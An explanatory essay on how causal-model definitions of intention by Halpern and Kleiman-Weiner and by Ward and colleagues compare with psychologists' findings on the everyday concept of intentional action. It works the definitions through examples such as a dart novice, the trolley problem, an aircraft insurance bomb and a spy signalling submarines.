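# How far causal-model definitions of intention match the ordinary concept of intentional action

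## What do people mean by "intentionally", and what is a causal model of an agent?

People distinguish what others do intentionally from what they do by accident or without noticing, and they rely heavily on this distinction when they blame, praise and punish. Philosophers have mostly studied the concept of intentional action by reflecting on it, while psychologists have questioned ordinary people, hoping to describe the *folk concept*, the shared everyday standard by which people judge that someone did something intentionally.

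More recently, researchers have also defined intention mathematically. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), the computer scientist Halpern and the cognitive scientist Kleiman-Weiner define what it is for an agent to intend an action or an outcome. Under their definition, what an agent intended depends on what it would have done, given its preferences and its beliefs about what causes what, if its action had made no difference to some outcome. Ward and co-authors published a related definition in 2024. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were partly concerned with artificial agents, but they also claim that their definitions give insight into commonsense intuitions about puzzling cases, and that claim can be tested against what people actually say.

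A novice at darts throws at the triple 20, a very difficult target, and hits it on his first try. His partner calls it a fluke, so he throws again and misses badly. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe gave this story to 141 undergraduates for their 1997 paper, *The Folk Concept of Intentionality*. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) reports that 77% agreed that he wanted to hit the triple 20 on each try, but only 16% said that he had hit it intentionally. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives a lottery winner as a similar case. She may have wanted to win, intended to win and believed that she would, but people still don't normally say that she won intentionally.

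To match the verdict that most of those students gave, a formula would need a term that separates what the novice was trying to do from what people will say he did intentionally. To choose that term, we first need to know what people require before they say someone did something "intentionally".

### How far people agree

It isn't obvious that people require anything specific before they call an action intentional. By the 1990s many philosophers had converged on the view that an action is intentional if the agent's intention causes it, where the intention is based on the agent's beliefs and desires. But that is a philosopher's idealised concept, and psychologists proposed competing lists of components. Fritz Heider's model included intention and desire but not belief, while Edward Jones and Keith Davis included belief and intention but not desire. Nobody could settle the dispute by consulting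 their own intuitions, because those intuitions differed.

Malle and Knobe's Study 1 tested whether people share a concept of intentional action at all. Participants read short descriptions of 20 behaviours and rated each one from 0 ("not at all" intentional) to 7 ("completely"). About half of them first read a working definition, which was that the person had a reason to do what she did and chose to do it. The others relied on their own understanding of the word. If "intentional" had no settled everyday meaning, the people without a definition should disagree more in their ratings than those who were given one.

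The definition had no effect on average agreement. Across the 20 behaviours, the ratings of any two people correlated at 0.64 on average, and one person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group. Malle and Nelson also report an inter-rater reliability of 0.99, but the 0.64 is a better guide to how closely two people will agree. The reliability statistic measures how stable the group's averaged ratings are, and it rises with the number of raters. Twenty people whose ratings correlate with one another at 0.64 would already reach about 0.97.

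Agreement on a rating scale can also hide disagreement about a plain yes or no. When Malle and Knobe made people classify each of the same 20 behaviours as intentional or not, respondents agreed strongly on 13, with fewer than 10% or more than 80% saying yes. They split on the other seven, with between 27% and 63% saying yes. Malle and Nelson consider these seven behaviours ambiguous. On their reading, people share a rule for combining the evidence, but the short descriptions give too little evidence to apply it, so people choose ratings near the middle of the scale and split when they have to answer yes or no. This is plausible, but the same numbers would also fit a concept whose cut-off varies somewhat from person to person, and the study was not designed to distinguish these explanations. Either way, only about two thirds of these behaviours have a firm lay verdict against which to test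 a formula.

Study 1 has held up. In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated it twice, with 46 and then 817 participants, and pre-registered both replications (recorded their plans before collecting the data). They again found high agreement between raters and no evidence that supplying a definition changes the ratings. However, people who judged the behaviours from the actor's perspective gave higher ratings of intentionality, on average, than people who judged them as observers. Correlations don't detect this kind of shift, because two people's ratings correlate perfectly even if one person rates every behaviour a point higher. So people may well agree about which behaviours are more intentional than others, but use a different threshold for calling a behaviour intentional when it is their own.

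Psychologists know less about how far the agreement extends beyond the populations they usually study. Malle and Nelson say that nobody had yet compared models of intentionality across cultures. They mention unpublished data in which Chinese respondents ranked helpful and socially agreeable acts as less intentional than American respondents did.

### What people say the word means

In Study 2, Malle and Knobe asked 159 undergraduates, "When you say that somebody performed an action intentionally, what does this mean?" Twenty offered only synonyms such as "on purpose". Two coders sorted the remaining answers into categories, four of which accounted for 96% of the meaningful definitions.

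| Component | What an answer had to mention | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | An intention to do it, or deciding, choosing, meaning or planning to | 51% | "She made a decision to perform the action." |
| Belief | Thoughts, beforehand, about the act or what would follow from it | 39% | "She thought about the act and its effect." |
| Desire | Wanting an outcome, or the outcome itself as a goal or aim | 27% | "He did it in hopes of getting some result." |
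| Awareness | Being aware of the act while performing it | 23% | "He knows what he is doing." |

Most people who gave a real definition named exactly one component, and nobody named all four. Malle and Knobe therefore assembled the four-part concept from many partial answers, and it may not be a concept that any one person holds. But the people who named two or more components distinguished between them, which is some evidence that individuals do hold it. One wrote that the person "meant to act that way and was motivated to do so", which separates intention from desire. Another distinguished thinking about the action beforehand from being fully aware of it while doing it. Malle and Nelson also point out that the question did not prompt people to give exhaustive answers.

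There is a more serious complaint about the coding. Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, obtained the original answers from Malle and Knobe and counted words. The word "intention" turned up in only three of the 159, although the coders had found the intention component in 51%. The gap comes from the breadth of the category, which took in deciding, choosing and planning. Skulmowski and colleagues think that these are different things, and that lumping them together lets the researchers' theory into the data. (They also suggest an innocent reason for the missing word: people avoid circular definitions, and it would be odd to explain "intentionally" by saying that there was an intention.)

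Skulmowski and colleagues then asked 131 native English speakers to invent three examples of someone doing something intentionally and three of someone doing something unintentionally, and to explain each one. Coders sorted the explanations into many narrow categories that stayed close to the participants' wording. Intention came up in 21% of the explanations of intentional actions, decision in 19%, thinking about the action beforehand in 18% and desire in 15%. Participants rarely mentioned belief explicitly. Knowledge of the consequences appeared in about 3% of the explanations and knowledge of how to perform the action in about 1%. The researchers concede, though, that it is hard to think about an action beforehand without having some beliefs about it. Awareness during the action played a minor part, and skill almost none.

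So both methods support including intention and desire. Support for belief is mostly implicit, and the case for awareness looks weaker than Study 2 alone would suggest. Skill was missing from the definitions in Study 2 as well, yet the students who judged the dart novice plainly cared about something beyond his wanting and trying. Evidently a component can affect how people judge a case even if they don't mention it when asked for a definition, perhaps because nobody doubts that an ordinary person has the skill to close a door or write a letter.

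### Five components in order

Malle and Knobe went on to test skill directly in a third study, with a story about tossing a coin, and added it to the list. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, states the resulting model compactly. People consider a behaviour intentional if the actor has

- a desire for an outcome,
- beliefs about a behaviour that leads to that outcome,
- a resulting intention to perform that behaviour,
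- the skill to perform it, and
- awareness of performing it.

Desire and belief come before intention and lead to it. A woman wants her plants to grow faster and believes that watering them twice a day will achieve this, so she forms an intention to water them twice a day. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, she would not have this reason to water them. Moving from desire and belief to intention involves some reasoning, and the result is a different state from either one alone. A person can want something for years without ever intending to do anything about it. Malle and Knobe (2001) later studied this difference between desire and intention.

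The intention is then the direct cause of the action, but this alone doesn't make the action intentional. The agent also needs the skill to do what she intends, and she has to know what she is doing while she does it. Neither skill nor awareness affects whether she has the intention.

The five-component model explains the case of the dart novice. He wants to hit the triple 20, believes that throwing the dart at it might get it there, forms the intention to throw, and knows what he is doing as he throws, but he lacks the skill. According to the model, he tried to hit the triple 20 and succeeded, but he did not hit it intentionally, which is what most of the students thought.

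To *intend an outcome* is to act in order to bring it about, whether or not it comes about. To *act intentionally* is to actually do the thing in a way that people would call intentional, which takes more than intending it. The novice intends to hit the triple 20 on both throws, but he doesn't hit it intentionally on either, and on the second he misses it.

An experiment by Malle and Nelson shows how much the difference matters to people. They had 72 undergraduates read about Joan Edmonds, who strongly dislikes her new colleague Jonathan Baite. She has heard that he hates getting phone calls at home, so she gleefully decides to call him from the office at six the next morning. When she gets there, she remembers that she also wanted to call her mother. In one version, she tries her mother, gets no answer, and then calls Baite. In the other, she dials her mother's number, but a switchboard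 error connects her to Baite. He is extremely annoyed in both versions.

On a scale from 0 to 7, the students gave Edmonds an average blame rating of 5.7 for calling Baite when she did it intentionally, and 1.5 when the switchboard did it for her. They blamed her about equally for having initially intended to call him, with ratings of 5.3 and 4.9, a difference well within chance. So they judged the intention and the call separately. In the accidental version, everything Edmonds had wished for happened on the morning she had planned it, but the students still let her off most of the blame for the call. These results come from only one story, but the gap is very large, and it would be difficult to explain if people meant only "she intended it and it happened" when they said "she did it intentionally".

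According to Malle and Nelson, people speak of agents as intending their own actions and desiring outcomes. Strictly, then, the novice intends to throw and desires the hit, and lawyers who speak of "intended consequences" are stretching the word. The formal definitions routinely apply "intend" to outcomes, but this mismatch is smaller than it seems. Malle and Nelson accept that an agent may desire a consequence and choose an action to bring it about, and such an agent intends the outcome in the sense given above.

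### Causal models from the beginning

The formal definitions need a way to describe an agent's situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a *structural causal model*, which they take from Halpern and Judea Pearl's work on defining causation. It consists of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others.

A variable stands for something that could turn out in more than one way. Two variables are enough for the dart game. Let A be the novice's action, with A = 1 if he throws at the triple 20 and A = 0 if he puts the dart down. Let O be the outcome, with O = 1 if a dart ends up in the triple 20 and O = 0 if none does.

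Whether a throw succeeds also depends on things the novice doesn't control, such as a slight tremor in his hand at the moment of release. The model handles these with *background variables*, whose values come from outside the model. One will do here. Let B = 1 if conditions happen to carry a thrown dart into the triple 20, and B = 0 if they don't. The equation for the outcome is then

O = A × B

so a dart ends up in the triple 20 exactly when he throws and conditions are right. The equation has a direction that ordinary algebra lacks. It expresses that O depends on A and B, and nobody could make the novice throw by tampering with O. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider only models without loops, in which one can put the variables in an order so that each depends only on earlier ones. In such a model, once the background variables have their values, one can work through the equations in order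 and find a single value for everything else.

A *setting* assigns a value to every background variable (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this a "context"). The dart game has two settings that matter, B = 1 and B = 0. Strictly, the model must also include a background variable that determines A, whether the novice throws, but we can ignore it when comparing what would happen under each action.

To make that kind of comparison, we *fix* a variable in the model, which means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving all the other equations alone. Suppose that the novice threw and hit, so the setting was B = 1. To work out what would have happened if he had put the dart down instead, we keep the setting, fix A at 0, and solve again: O = 0 × 1 = 0. No dart would have ended up in the triple 20. Causal models use this procedure to interpret statements about what would have happened,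 and the definitions of intention depend on such statements throughout.

One can fix an outcome as well as an action. Suppose the partner pushes a spare dart into the triple 20 by hand. The equation O = A × B no longer applies, and O = 1 whatever the novice does. Fixing O at 1 is different from finding out that O = 1. Somebody who comes back from the bar, sees a dart in the triple 20 and knows that the game is working normally can infer that the novice threw. Somebody who knows that the partner put the dart there can't infer from it whether the novice threw, because the partner's interference stopped the outcome from depending on the throw.

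So far the model leaves out what the novice thinks and wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add both. The agent has a probability for each combination of a causal model and a setting that it considers possible. It can therefore be unsure about the setting (whether the dart will fly straight) and about the equations (whether the dart is so blunt that it will bounce off the board however well the novice throws). The agent also has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each *world*, a complete assignment of values to the non-background variables. Worlds the agent likes better get larger numbers. The probabilities and the utility function together make up the agent's *epistemic state*.

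In a made-up example, the novice is sure of the equation and gives B = 1 a probability of 0.05. He values a dart in the triple 20 at 60, which is what it scores, and the bother of throwing at −1. The world in which he throws and hits is then worth 59 to him, throwing and missing is worth −1, and putting the dart down is worth 0. In a fourth world, A = 0 and O = 1, a dart is in the triple 20 though he never threw. The equation on its own can't produce that world, but his utility function still assigns it 60.

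The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is:

EU(a) = sum, over all models M and settings b, of Pr(M, b) × utility of the world that results from fixing A at a in M and b

The expected utility of throwing is 0.05 × 59 + 0.95 × (−1) = 2.95 − 0.95 = 2, and the expected utility of putting the dart down is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility, so an agent with these preferences and beliefs will throw. The expected utility of throwing is the same whether this dart hits or misses, because the novice has to choose before he learns which setting he is in.

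If the partner first pushes the spare dart into the triple 20 and the novice knows it, throwing is worth 59 and putting his dart down is worth 60, because O is fixed at 1. He now does better by putting the dart down, although neither his preferences nor his estimate of his own aim has changed.

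## How do causal-model definitions decide what an agent intends?

The novice no longer has a reason to throw once the spare dart is in the triple 20. Causal-model definitions of intention generalize this test. Under these definitions, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative would serve the agent at least as well were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants and so makes them grow. If the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow. She may also get her shoes wet. If her shoes were going to get wet whatever she did, she would have just as much reason to water the plants, so she doesn't intend to get them wet, even if she knew it would happen. We can therefore separate what Alice intended from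 what she merely expected by asking what she would prefer in a situation that may never arise, without having to identify a further inner state as her intention.

Causal-model definitions derive an agent's intentions from utilities, probabilities and causal equations. This is more ambitious than the usual approach in formal theories of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, which, according to Ward and colleagues, treat intention as a primitive, so the theorist has to specify the agent's intentions by hand. In their textbook on multi-agent systems, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which reports the remark, describes consensus on a definition as still an open problem.

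### The influence-diagram version

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, stated the test for *influence diagrams*, which are graphs with separate nodes for the agent's decisions, states of the world and sources of utility. Arrows connect each node to the nodes that depend on it. A *policy* gives a value to every decision node, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility.

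One example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and an agent can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the diagram, saving the five is worth 5 and the man's death is worth −1. Throwing the switch also carries a small penalty because it departs from the default of doing nothing, but it is still the optimal policy.

The definition then proceeds in two steps. The first is to find the *best foreseen outcome*, which is the complete assignment of values z that maximises

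U(z) × P(z, given the optimal policy)

In the best outcome the agent can foresee, the five live and the man dies. That outcome includes side effects, so the second step narrows it down to what the agent intends. We remove nodes from the diagram and work out the optimal policy again. The intention is a minimal set of nodes whose removal changes the optimal policy, together with the values those nodes have in the best foreseen outcome. The agent still throws the switch if we remove the nodes for the man on the side track, but leaves it alone if we remove the nodes for the five, because it then has nothing to gain. So the agent intends to save the five but not to kill the man.

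Both steps have technical weaknesses. The product in the first step depends on where the zero of the utility scale is set, which expected utility theory otherwise treats as arbitrary. If every outcome has negative utility, the product even favours the unlikely ones. The second step leaves unclear what should happen to nodes that depended on a removed node. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, finds the definition ambiguous here and substitutes a rule that forbids that node to take its foreseen value.

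Fixing a variable, unlike removing it, leaves every variable downstream with a definite value. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix variables instead of removing them, and report that the two versions of the definition agree on the standard examples for essentially the same reasons.

### Intending an action

The Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner definition begins with actions. An agent intended action a, in a given model and setting, if

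- the agent actually did a there,
- at least one other action was possible, and
- EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every possible action a′.

The novice's throw meets all three conditions, since it is worth 2 to him and putting the dart down is worth 0. A person with epilepsy does not intend to have a seizure, because nothing else is possible. Whether someone who obeys a gunman intends to obey depends on the model. He does if the model includes refusing and being shot as an option, but not if obeying is the only feasible action in the model.

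This part of the definition covers what the agent did, but not the purpose of the action. The doctor who operates on a dying patient and the novice who throws a dart both intended their actions, but we also want to know which results they intended.

### Intending to affect a variable

For results, we need to compare the agent's action with an alternative that comes with some of the same effects. Let O be a set of outcome variables. Write EU(a′, O ← a) for the expected utility of doing a′ when the variables in O nevertheless take the values they would have had under a:

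EU(a′, O ← a) = sum, over all models M and settings b, of Pr(M, b) × utility of the world that results from fixing A at a′ and fixing O at the values it would take under a, in M and b

The definition also needs a *reference set*, REF(a), which contains the alternatives with which we compare a. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if there is a set of variables O′, containing everything in O and possibly more, such that

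(a) EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ ← a) for at least one a′ in REF(a), and

(b) EU(a) > EU(a′, O* ← a) for every a′ in REF(a) and every proper subset O* of O′.

Condition (a) is the guarantee test. Condition (b) is the *minimality condition*, and it keeps variables out of O′ unless the test needs them.

When the agent isn't sure what will happen, as with the novice, "guaranteed" means that O is fixed in each setting at the value it would have had if he had thrown. That value is 1 in the setting where conditions are right (probability 0.05) and 0 in the other, whereas the spare dart fixed O at 1 in both. Putting the dart down is then worth 0.05 × 60 = 3, because he gets the same chance of a hit without the bother of throwing. Throwing is worth 2, so condition (a) holds. The only smaller set is the empty one. With nothing fixed, putting the dart down is worth 0, which is less than 2, so condition (b) holds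 as well. The novice therefore intends to affect whether a dart ends up in the triple 20.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a story about Louis to explain why their definition allows the larger set O′ instead of testing each variable separately. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis, Sibella's death is worth nothing to him, and jail is worth −200. If planting the bomb carries a 10% chance of jail and is otherwise sure to work, it is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If we hold Rufus's death fixed whatever Louis does, not planting the bomb is worth 100, more than 80. If we hold only Sibella's death fixed, not planting it is worth 0, less than 80. So Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but does not intend to affect whether Sibella dies.

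Now suppose Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If we fix Rufus's death, not planting it is worth only 50, because Sibella would survive. Not planting it is also worth 50 if we fix only Sibella's death. Neither death passes the test alone, so we would have to conclude that Louis intends to kill neither, even though he wants both dead and plants the bomb. If we fix both deaths, not planting the bomb is worth 100 and the test succeeds. Both deaths belong to a minimal set that passes, so he intends to affect both.

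Without the minimality condition (b), the definition would count too many outcomes as intended. In the first story, fixing both deaths also gives 100, so Sibella's death would count as something Louis intended to affect merely because we had fixed it alongside Rufus's. Condition (b) excludes her death because fixing Rufus's death alone is enough to pass the test.

Condition (b) also requires a to have been strictly better than every action in the reference set to begin with, because the empty set is among the smaller sets. Someone who takes one of two identical tins of soup intends to get some soup if the comparison is with taking no tin, but if it is with taking the other tin, she intends her action without intending to affect anything by it. Kleiman-Weiner and his co-authors had earlier compared an action with all the others. Under the 2018 definition, the modeller chooses the reference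 set, and doing nothing is often the natural comparison.

### Intending a particular result

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending any particular value of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing the operation is dangerous but nothing else can save him. The patient dies. The doctor certainly meant to affect whether the patient lived, but it would be absurd to conclude that she intended his death.

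The last part of the definition picks out the value. An agent intends to bring about O = o by doing a if

- the agent intends to affect O by doing a,
- the agent gives some positive probability to a model and setting in which a results in O = o, and
- of all the values of O that the agent thinks a might result in, fixing O at o gives the highest expected utility.

Suppose the operation has a 30% chance of success, and that a cure is worth 100 to the doctor, a death 0, and the act of operating −10. The expected value of operating is 30 − 10 = 20. If the outcome were fixed at whatever operating would have produced, not operating would have an expected value of 30, which is higher, so she intends to affect the outcome. Operating could result in either a cure or a death, and a cure is better for her, so she intends to cure the patient, whether or not she succeeds.

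The same is true of the novice. A hit is possible and is the best result he can get, so he intends to hit the triple 20 on both throws. This includes the throw that misses badly, because none of the conditions requires O = o to occur.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have some reservations about this result when the outcome is unlikely. They concede that it sounds strange to say someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, and that "hopes" seems the better word. In criminal law, however, an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, and then hits, still directly intended to shoot his victim, as Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. If the long odds excused him, people could attempt unlikely murders with impunity. On this point, the formula is closer to the criminal law than to the way people talk about lottery tickets.

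The requirement that o be the best possible value is harder to defend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner themselves point out that the ticket buyer would be happy with any prize over $10,000, and Ward and co-authors object to it for another reason, discussed below.

### The bomb on the aircraft

The examples so far have few variables, but in a longer causal chain the definition also has to distinguish means from side effects. Ashton tests it on a case from the Law Commission of England and Wales. The owner of an aircraft can either put a bomb on it to collect the insurance or go shopping, and he chooses the bomb. He knows that the people on board are virtually certain to die if it explodes, but he does not act in order to kill them.

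In the simplest version, everything works as the owner expects. Let A = 1 if he decides to plant the bomb and A = 0 if he goes shopping. The other variables also take the value 1 or 0, and the equations are

Bomb on board = A

Explosion = Bomb on board

Payout = Explosion

Deaths = Explosion

Shopping = 1 − A

Ashton gives the payout a utility of 100, shopping a utility of 1, and the deaths an unspecified negative utility. If the deaths are assigned −50, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and shopping is worth 1, so the owner plants the bomb.

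To find out which results he intends, we suppose he goes shopping instead of planting the bomb, and we fix one variable at a time at the value it would have had if he had planted it. A variable passes the test if shopping is then worth at least 50.

| What we fix | What shopping is then worth | At least 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| Payout | 100 + 1 = 101 | Yes |
| Explosion | 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 | Yes |
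| Bomb on board | 100 − 50 + 1 = 51 | Yes |
| Deaths | −50 + 1 = −49 | No |

Fixing the payout gives the owner his money with nobody hurt. Fixing the explosion also produces the payout and the deaths, because their equations still hold, so he gets the same outcomes as before and can go shopping as well. If only the deaths are fixed, the passengers die and he gets no money.

The owner therefore intends the payout, the explosion and the presence of the bomb. Each variable passes the test on its own, and the only smaller set, the empty one, fails because shopping is then worth only 1. Each variable's value is also the best available, since it is the only one possible if he plants the bomb.

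The deaths here fail on their own, but so did each of the deaths in Louis's second plot, so we also have to check whether the deaths here belong to some larger set that passes and contains nothing unnecessary. They don't, because any set that passes must include the payout, the explosion or the bomb. If we fix none of these, shopping is worth at most 1. Any one of these three passes without the deaths, so a set that also includes the deaths is never minimal.

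Ashton reaches the same conclusion about the deaths differently. He fixes the bomb, the explosion, the payout and the deaths together, which makes shopping worth 51 with the numbers used here, and he treats the first three as what the owner intends to affect. The set of four passes the guarantee test, but it isn't minimal under the 2018 definition, because the payout alone would be enough to pass. Ashton acknowledges in a footnote that the definition could be read as picking out only the payout.

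Ashton also changes the minimality condition slightly, so that it covers only smaller sets that still contain the variable in question. The payout and the deaths together make shopping worth 51. The only smaller set that contains the deaths is the deaths alone, which makes shopping worth −49. On this wording, the owner would intend to affect the deaths. To get the opposite verdict, which Ashton, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner all want, we have to consider every smaller set, including those that leave the deaths out.

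The verdict doesn't depend much on the figure of −50. If the deaths were worth −98 to the owner, planting the bomb would be worth 2, so he would still prefer it to shopping and still wouldn't intend the deaths. If they were worth less than −99, he would go shopping. So however terrible he finds the deaths, either he doesn't plant the bomb or the deaths count as a side effect. English law has a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects that the agent knew were virtually certain.

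The law and the formula both treat the means to an end as intended. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. The explosion is also a means in the owner's plan, since he needs his aircraft destroyed to get his money, even if he has no wish to see it destroyed.

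We can change these verdicts in two ways without changing the crime. One is to change the utility of a world that can't occur. If we fix the payout and send the owner shopping, the insurers pay for an undamaged aircraft. The calculation above gives him the full 100 in that world, but Ashton asks whether he should get it, given that the situation makes no sense. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him only if the aircraft has exploded. Fixing the payout alone then leaves shopping worth 1, so the payout fails, while the explosion still passes at 51. Adding the payout to the explosion doesn't make the payout intended, because the explosion passes without it. The owner would then intend to blow up his aircraft but not to collect the insurance, which is clearly the wrong way round.

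The other is to choose different variables. If the modeller had a single variable for "the aircraft and everyone on it are destroyed", that variable would be a means to the payout, and the owner would intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that what an agent intends can depend on the choice of variables. They discuss a version of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, an agent who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has one variable for both, the agent intends his death. They think the single-variable model is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is a reasonable suggestion, but someone has to settle how the agent divides up the situation before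 applying the formula.

### Adding settings

Ward and co-authors keep the guarantee test and the minimality condition but change what one fixes. They use a *structural causal influence model*, which is a structural causal model with some variables marked as decisions and others as utilities. To define intention, they use the model to represent the world as the agent believes it to be. Instead of an action, they consider a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes.

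The main change concerns settings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix a variable in every setting the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues allow us to fix it in some settings and leave it alone in others. They call this a *contextual intervention*. For a variable Y and a chosen set of settings w,

- in a setting that belongs to w, Y takes the value it would have had under the agent's actual policy;
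- in any other setting, Y follows its ordinary equation.

Let π be the agent's policy and REF(π) a reference set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables O in a setting e if

1. there is a set of variables **Y** that contains O, and for each variable in **Y** a set of settings in which we fix it, with e among the settings chosen for every variable in O;
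2. some alternative policy π̂ in REF(π) satisfies EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, **Y** ← π in the chosen settings); and
3. the inequality fails if we drop any variable from **Y** or any setting from the chosen sets.

Minimality now applies to both variables and settings. Each variable, and each setting in which we fix it, must be part of the agent's reason for choosing its policy.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the Ward definition as the question of whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed whatever it did. This is a good first approximation, but it leaves out the settings and is slightly too strict. The definition's inequality holds even when an alternative only becomes exactly as good as the agent's policy, which may give the agent no particular reason to switch.

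The calculation for the aircraft example stays the same, because the simple version has only one setting and the only policies are planting the bomb and going shopping. Ward and co-authors give a milder example with the same structure. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intentionally causes the payout but not the loss of the car.

Settings matter when the agent's aim depends on the circumstances. Ward and co-authors imagine a spy who has infiltrated an enemy navy and signals to its submarines. A minefield lies either to the east or to the west of them. The spy knows where it is and wants to send the submarines into it. He intentionally causes them to go east when the minefield is in the east, and west when it is in the west.

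The paper gives no numbers for this case, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the minefield is in the east with probability 0.7 and in the west with probability 0.3, the submarines always follow the signal, and the spy gets a utility of 10 if they enter the minefield and 0 otherwise. His policy of signalling the side with the mines then has an expected utility of 10, compared with 0 for the alternative policy of signalling the clear side.

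We now suppose that the spy signals the clear side, but fix the submarines' direction at what it would have been under his actual policy. If we fix it only in the setting where the mines are in the east, the alternative is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and if we fix it only where they are in the west, it is worth 3. The inequality holds only when we fix the direction in both settings, which brings the value to 10. The spy therefore intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east and west when they are in the west.

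The Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner definition gives a different result for the submarines' direction. The spy intends to affect the direction, by the calculation we have just done with both settings fixed. The direction he intends is the one that is best on average. Fixing it at east is worth 7 and fixing it at west is worth 3, so according to the definition he intends the submarines to go east, even on a night when he knows the mines are in the west and sends the submarines there to be destroyed. This is an example of Ward and co-authors' general objection to the 2018 definition, that an agent might not intend outcomes that were intuitively the reason for its choice. One could defend the definition by adding a variable for whether the submarines enter the minefield, since the spy does intend them to enter it under the definition. But that only helps if the modeller thinks to add the variable, and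 the result for the direction would still be wrong.

Choosing settings also excludes lucky successes. Suppose that the signal gets lost with probability 0.2, and that the submarines then pick either direction with equal probability. The spy's policy is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, and signalling the clear side is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. If we fix the direction in all the settings where the signal arrives, the alternative rises by 8 to 9, which is just enough to match the spy's policy. Fixing the direction in the settings where the signal gets lost changes nothing, because the submarines do the same thing there under either policy. The minimality condition therefore excludes those settings. If the signal gets lost and the submarines enter the minefield anyway, the spy gets what he wanted, but by this definition he does not intentionally cause it.

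That seems right, but the result is odder if the spy's only alternative is to stay silent and submarines that hear nothing also pick a direction at random. On some nights, the submarines then follow his signal into the mines but would have gone that way by chance if he had said nothing. Fixing their direction on those nights adds nothing to the value of staying silent, so the minimality condition drops those nights. According to the definition, the spy does not intentionally cause the submarines to enter the minefield on those nights, even though they went there because he told them to. We can avoid this by adding "signal the clear side" to the reference set, so here too the verdict depends on the modeller's choice of reference set, which the formula does not specify.

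The two definitions are still closely related. Ward and co-authors prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in the Halpern–Kleiman-Weiner sense, then it intentionally causes that variable's value in at least one setting under their own definition. The proof starts by fixing the variable in every setting, then removes settings until no more can be removed. At least one must remain, because otherwise the variable wasn't needed. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes according to its own model, and they offer a separate version of their definition for cases where one can observe an agent's behaviour but not its beliefs.

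The novice at darts shows how the difference matters for ordinary judgments. Under the Ward definition, we need to fix the outcome only in the setting where conditions are right, so putting the dart down is worth 3 and throwing it is worth 2. He therefore intentionally causes the hit on his first throw but not the miss on his second. Yet few of Malle and Knobe's students said that the hit was intentional. Ward and co-authors state that their notion is distinct from intentional action, and that they mean the intention *with which* an agent acts. Their phrase "intentionally causes" is thus a technical term that can apply where most people would not say "intentionally".

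Each component of the folk concept can now be matched with its nearest candidate in the formulas:

- Desire: the utility function.
- Belief: the agent's causal model or models, with the probabilities it gives to them and to their settings.
- Intention: the agent's preference for its action or policy over the alternatives, together with the fact that this preference disappears once we fix the outcome.
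- Skill: nothing specific. The closest candidates are the probability that the action will produce the outcome and, in the Ward definition, the limit to settings where the outcome depends on the policy.
- Awareness: nothing specific. The closest candidate is the use of the agent's own model, in which its action appears as one of the variables.

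## Do utilities capture desire?

Of the five components, desire has the most obvious counterpart in the formulas. A utility function ranks results by how much the agent likes them, which is roughly what people mean when they say somebody wants one thing more than another. We don't need a theory of what desires are to judge the match. Malle and Knobe put that question aside in their 2001 work on desire and intention, and asked how people use the two concepts to interpret each other's behaviour. The utility function therefore has to explain behaviour in the way people use desire to explain it.

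Utilities differ slightly in form from desires. People want particular things, such as a dart in the triple 20, whereas the 2018 definition gives utilities only to complete worlds. To find out how much the novice wants a hit, we compare two worlds that differ only in whether a dart is in the triple 20. Their utilities differ by 60 whether or not he throws. In other cases the difference can depend on circumstances, but so can ordinary desires. Someone may want mustard only if there is a sausage to go with it.

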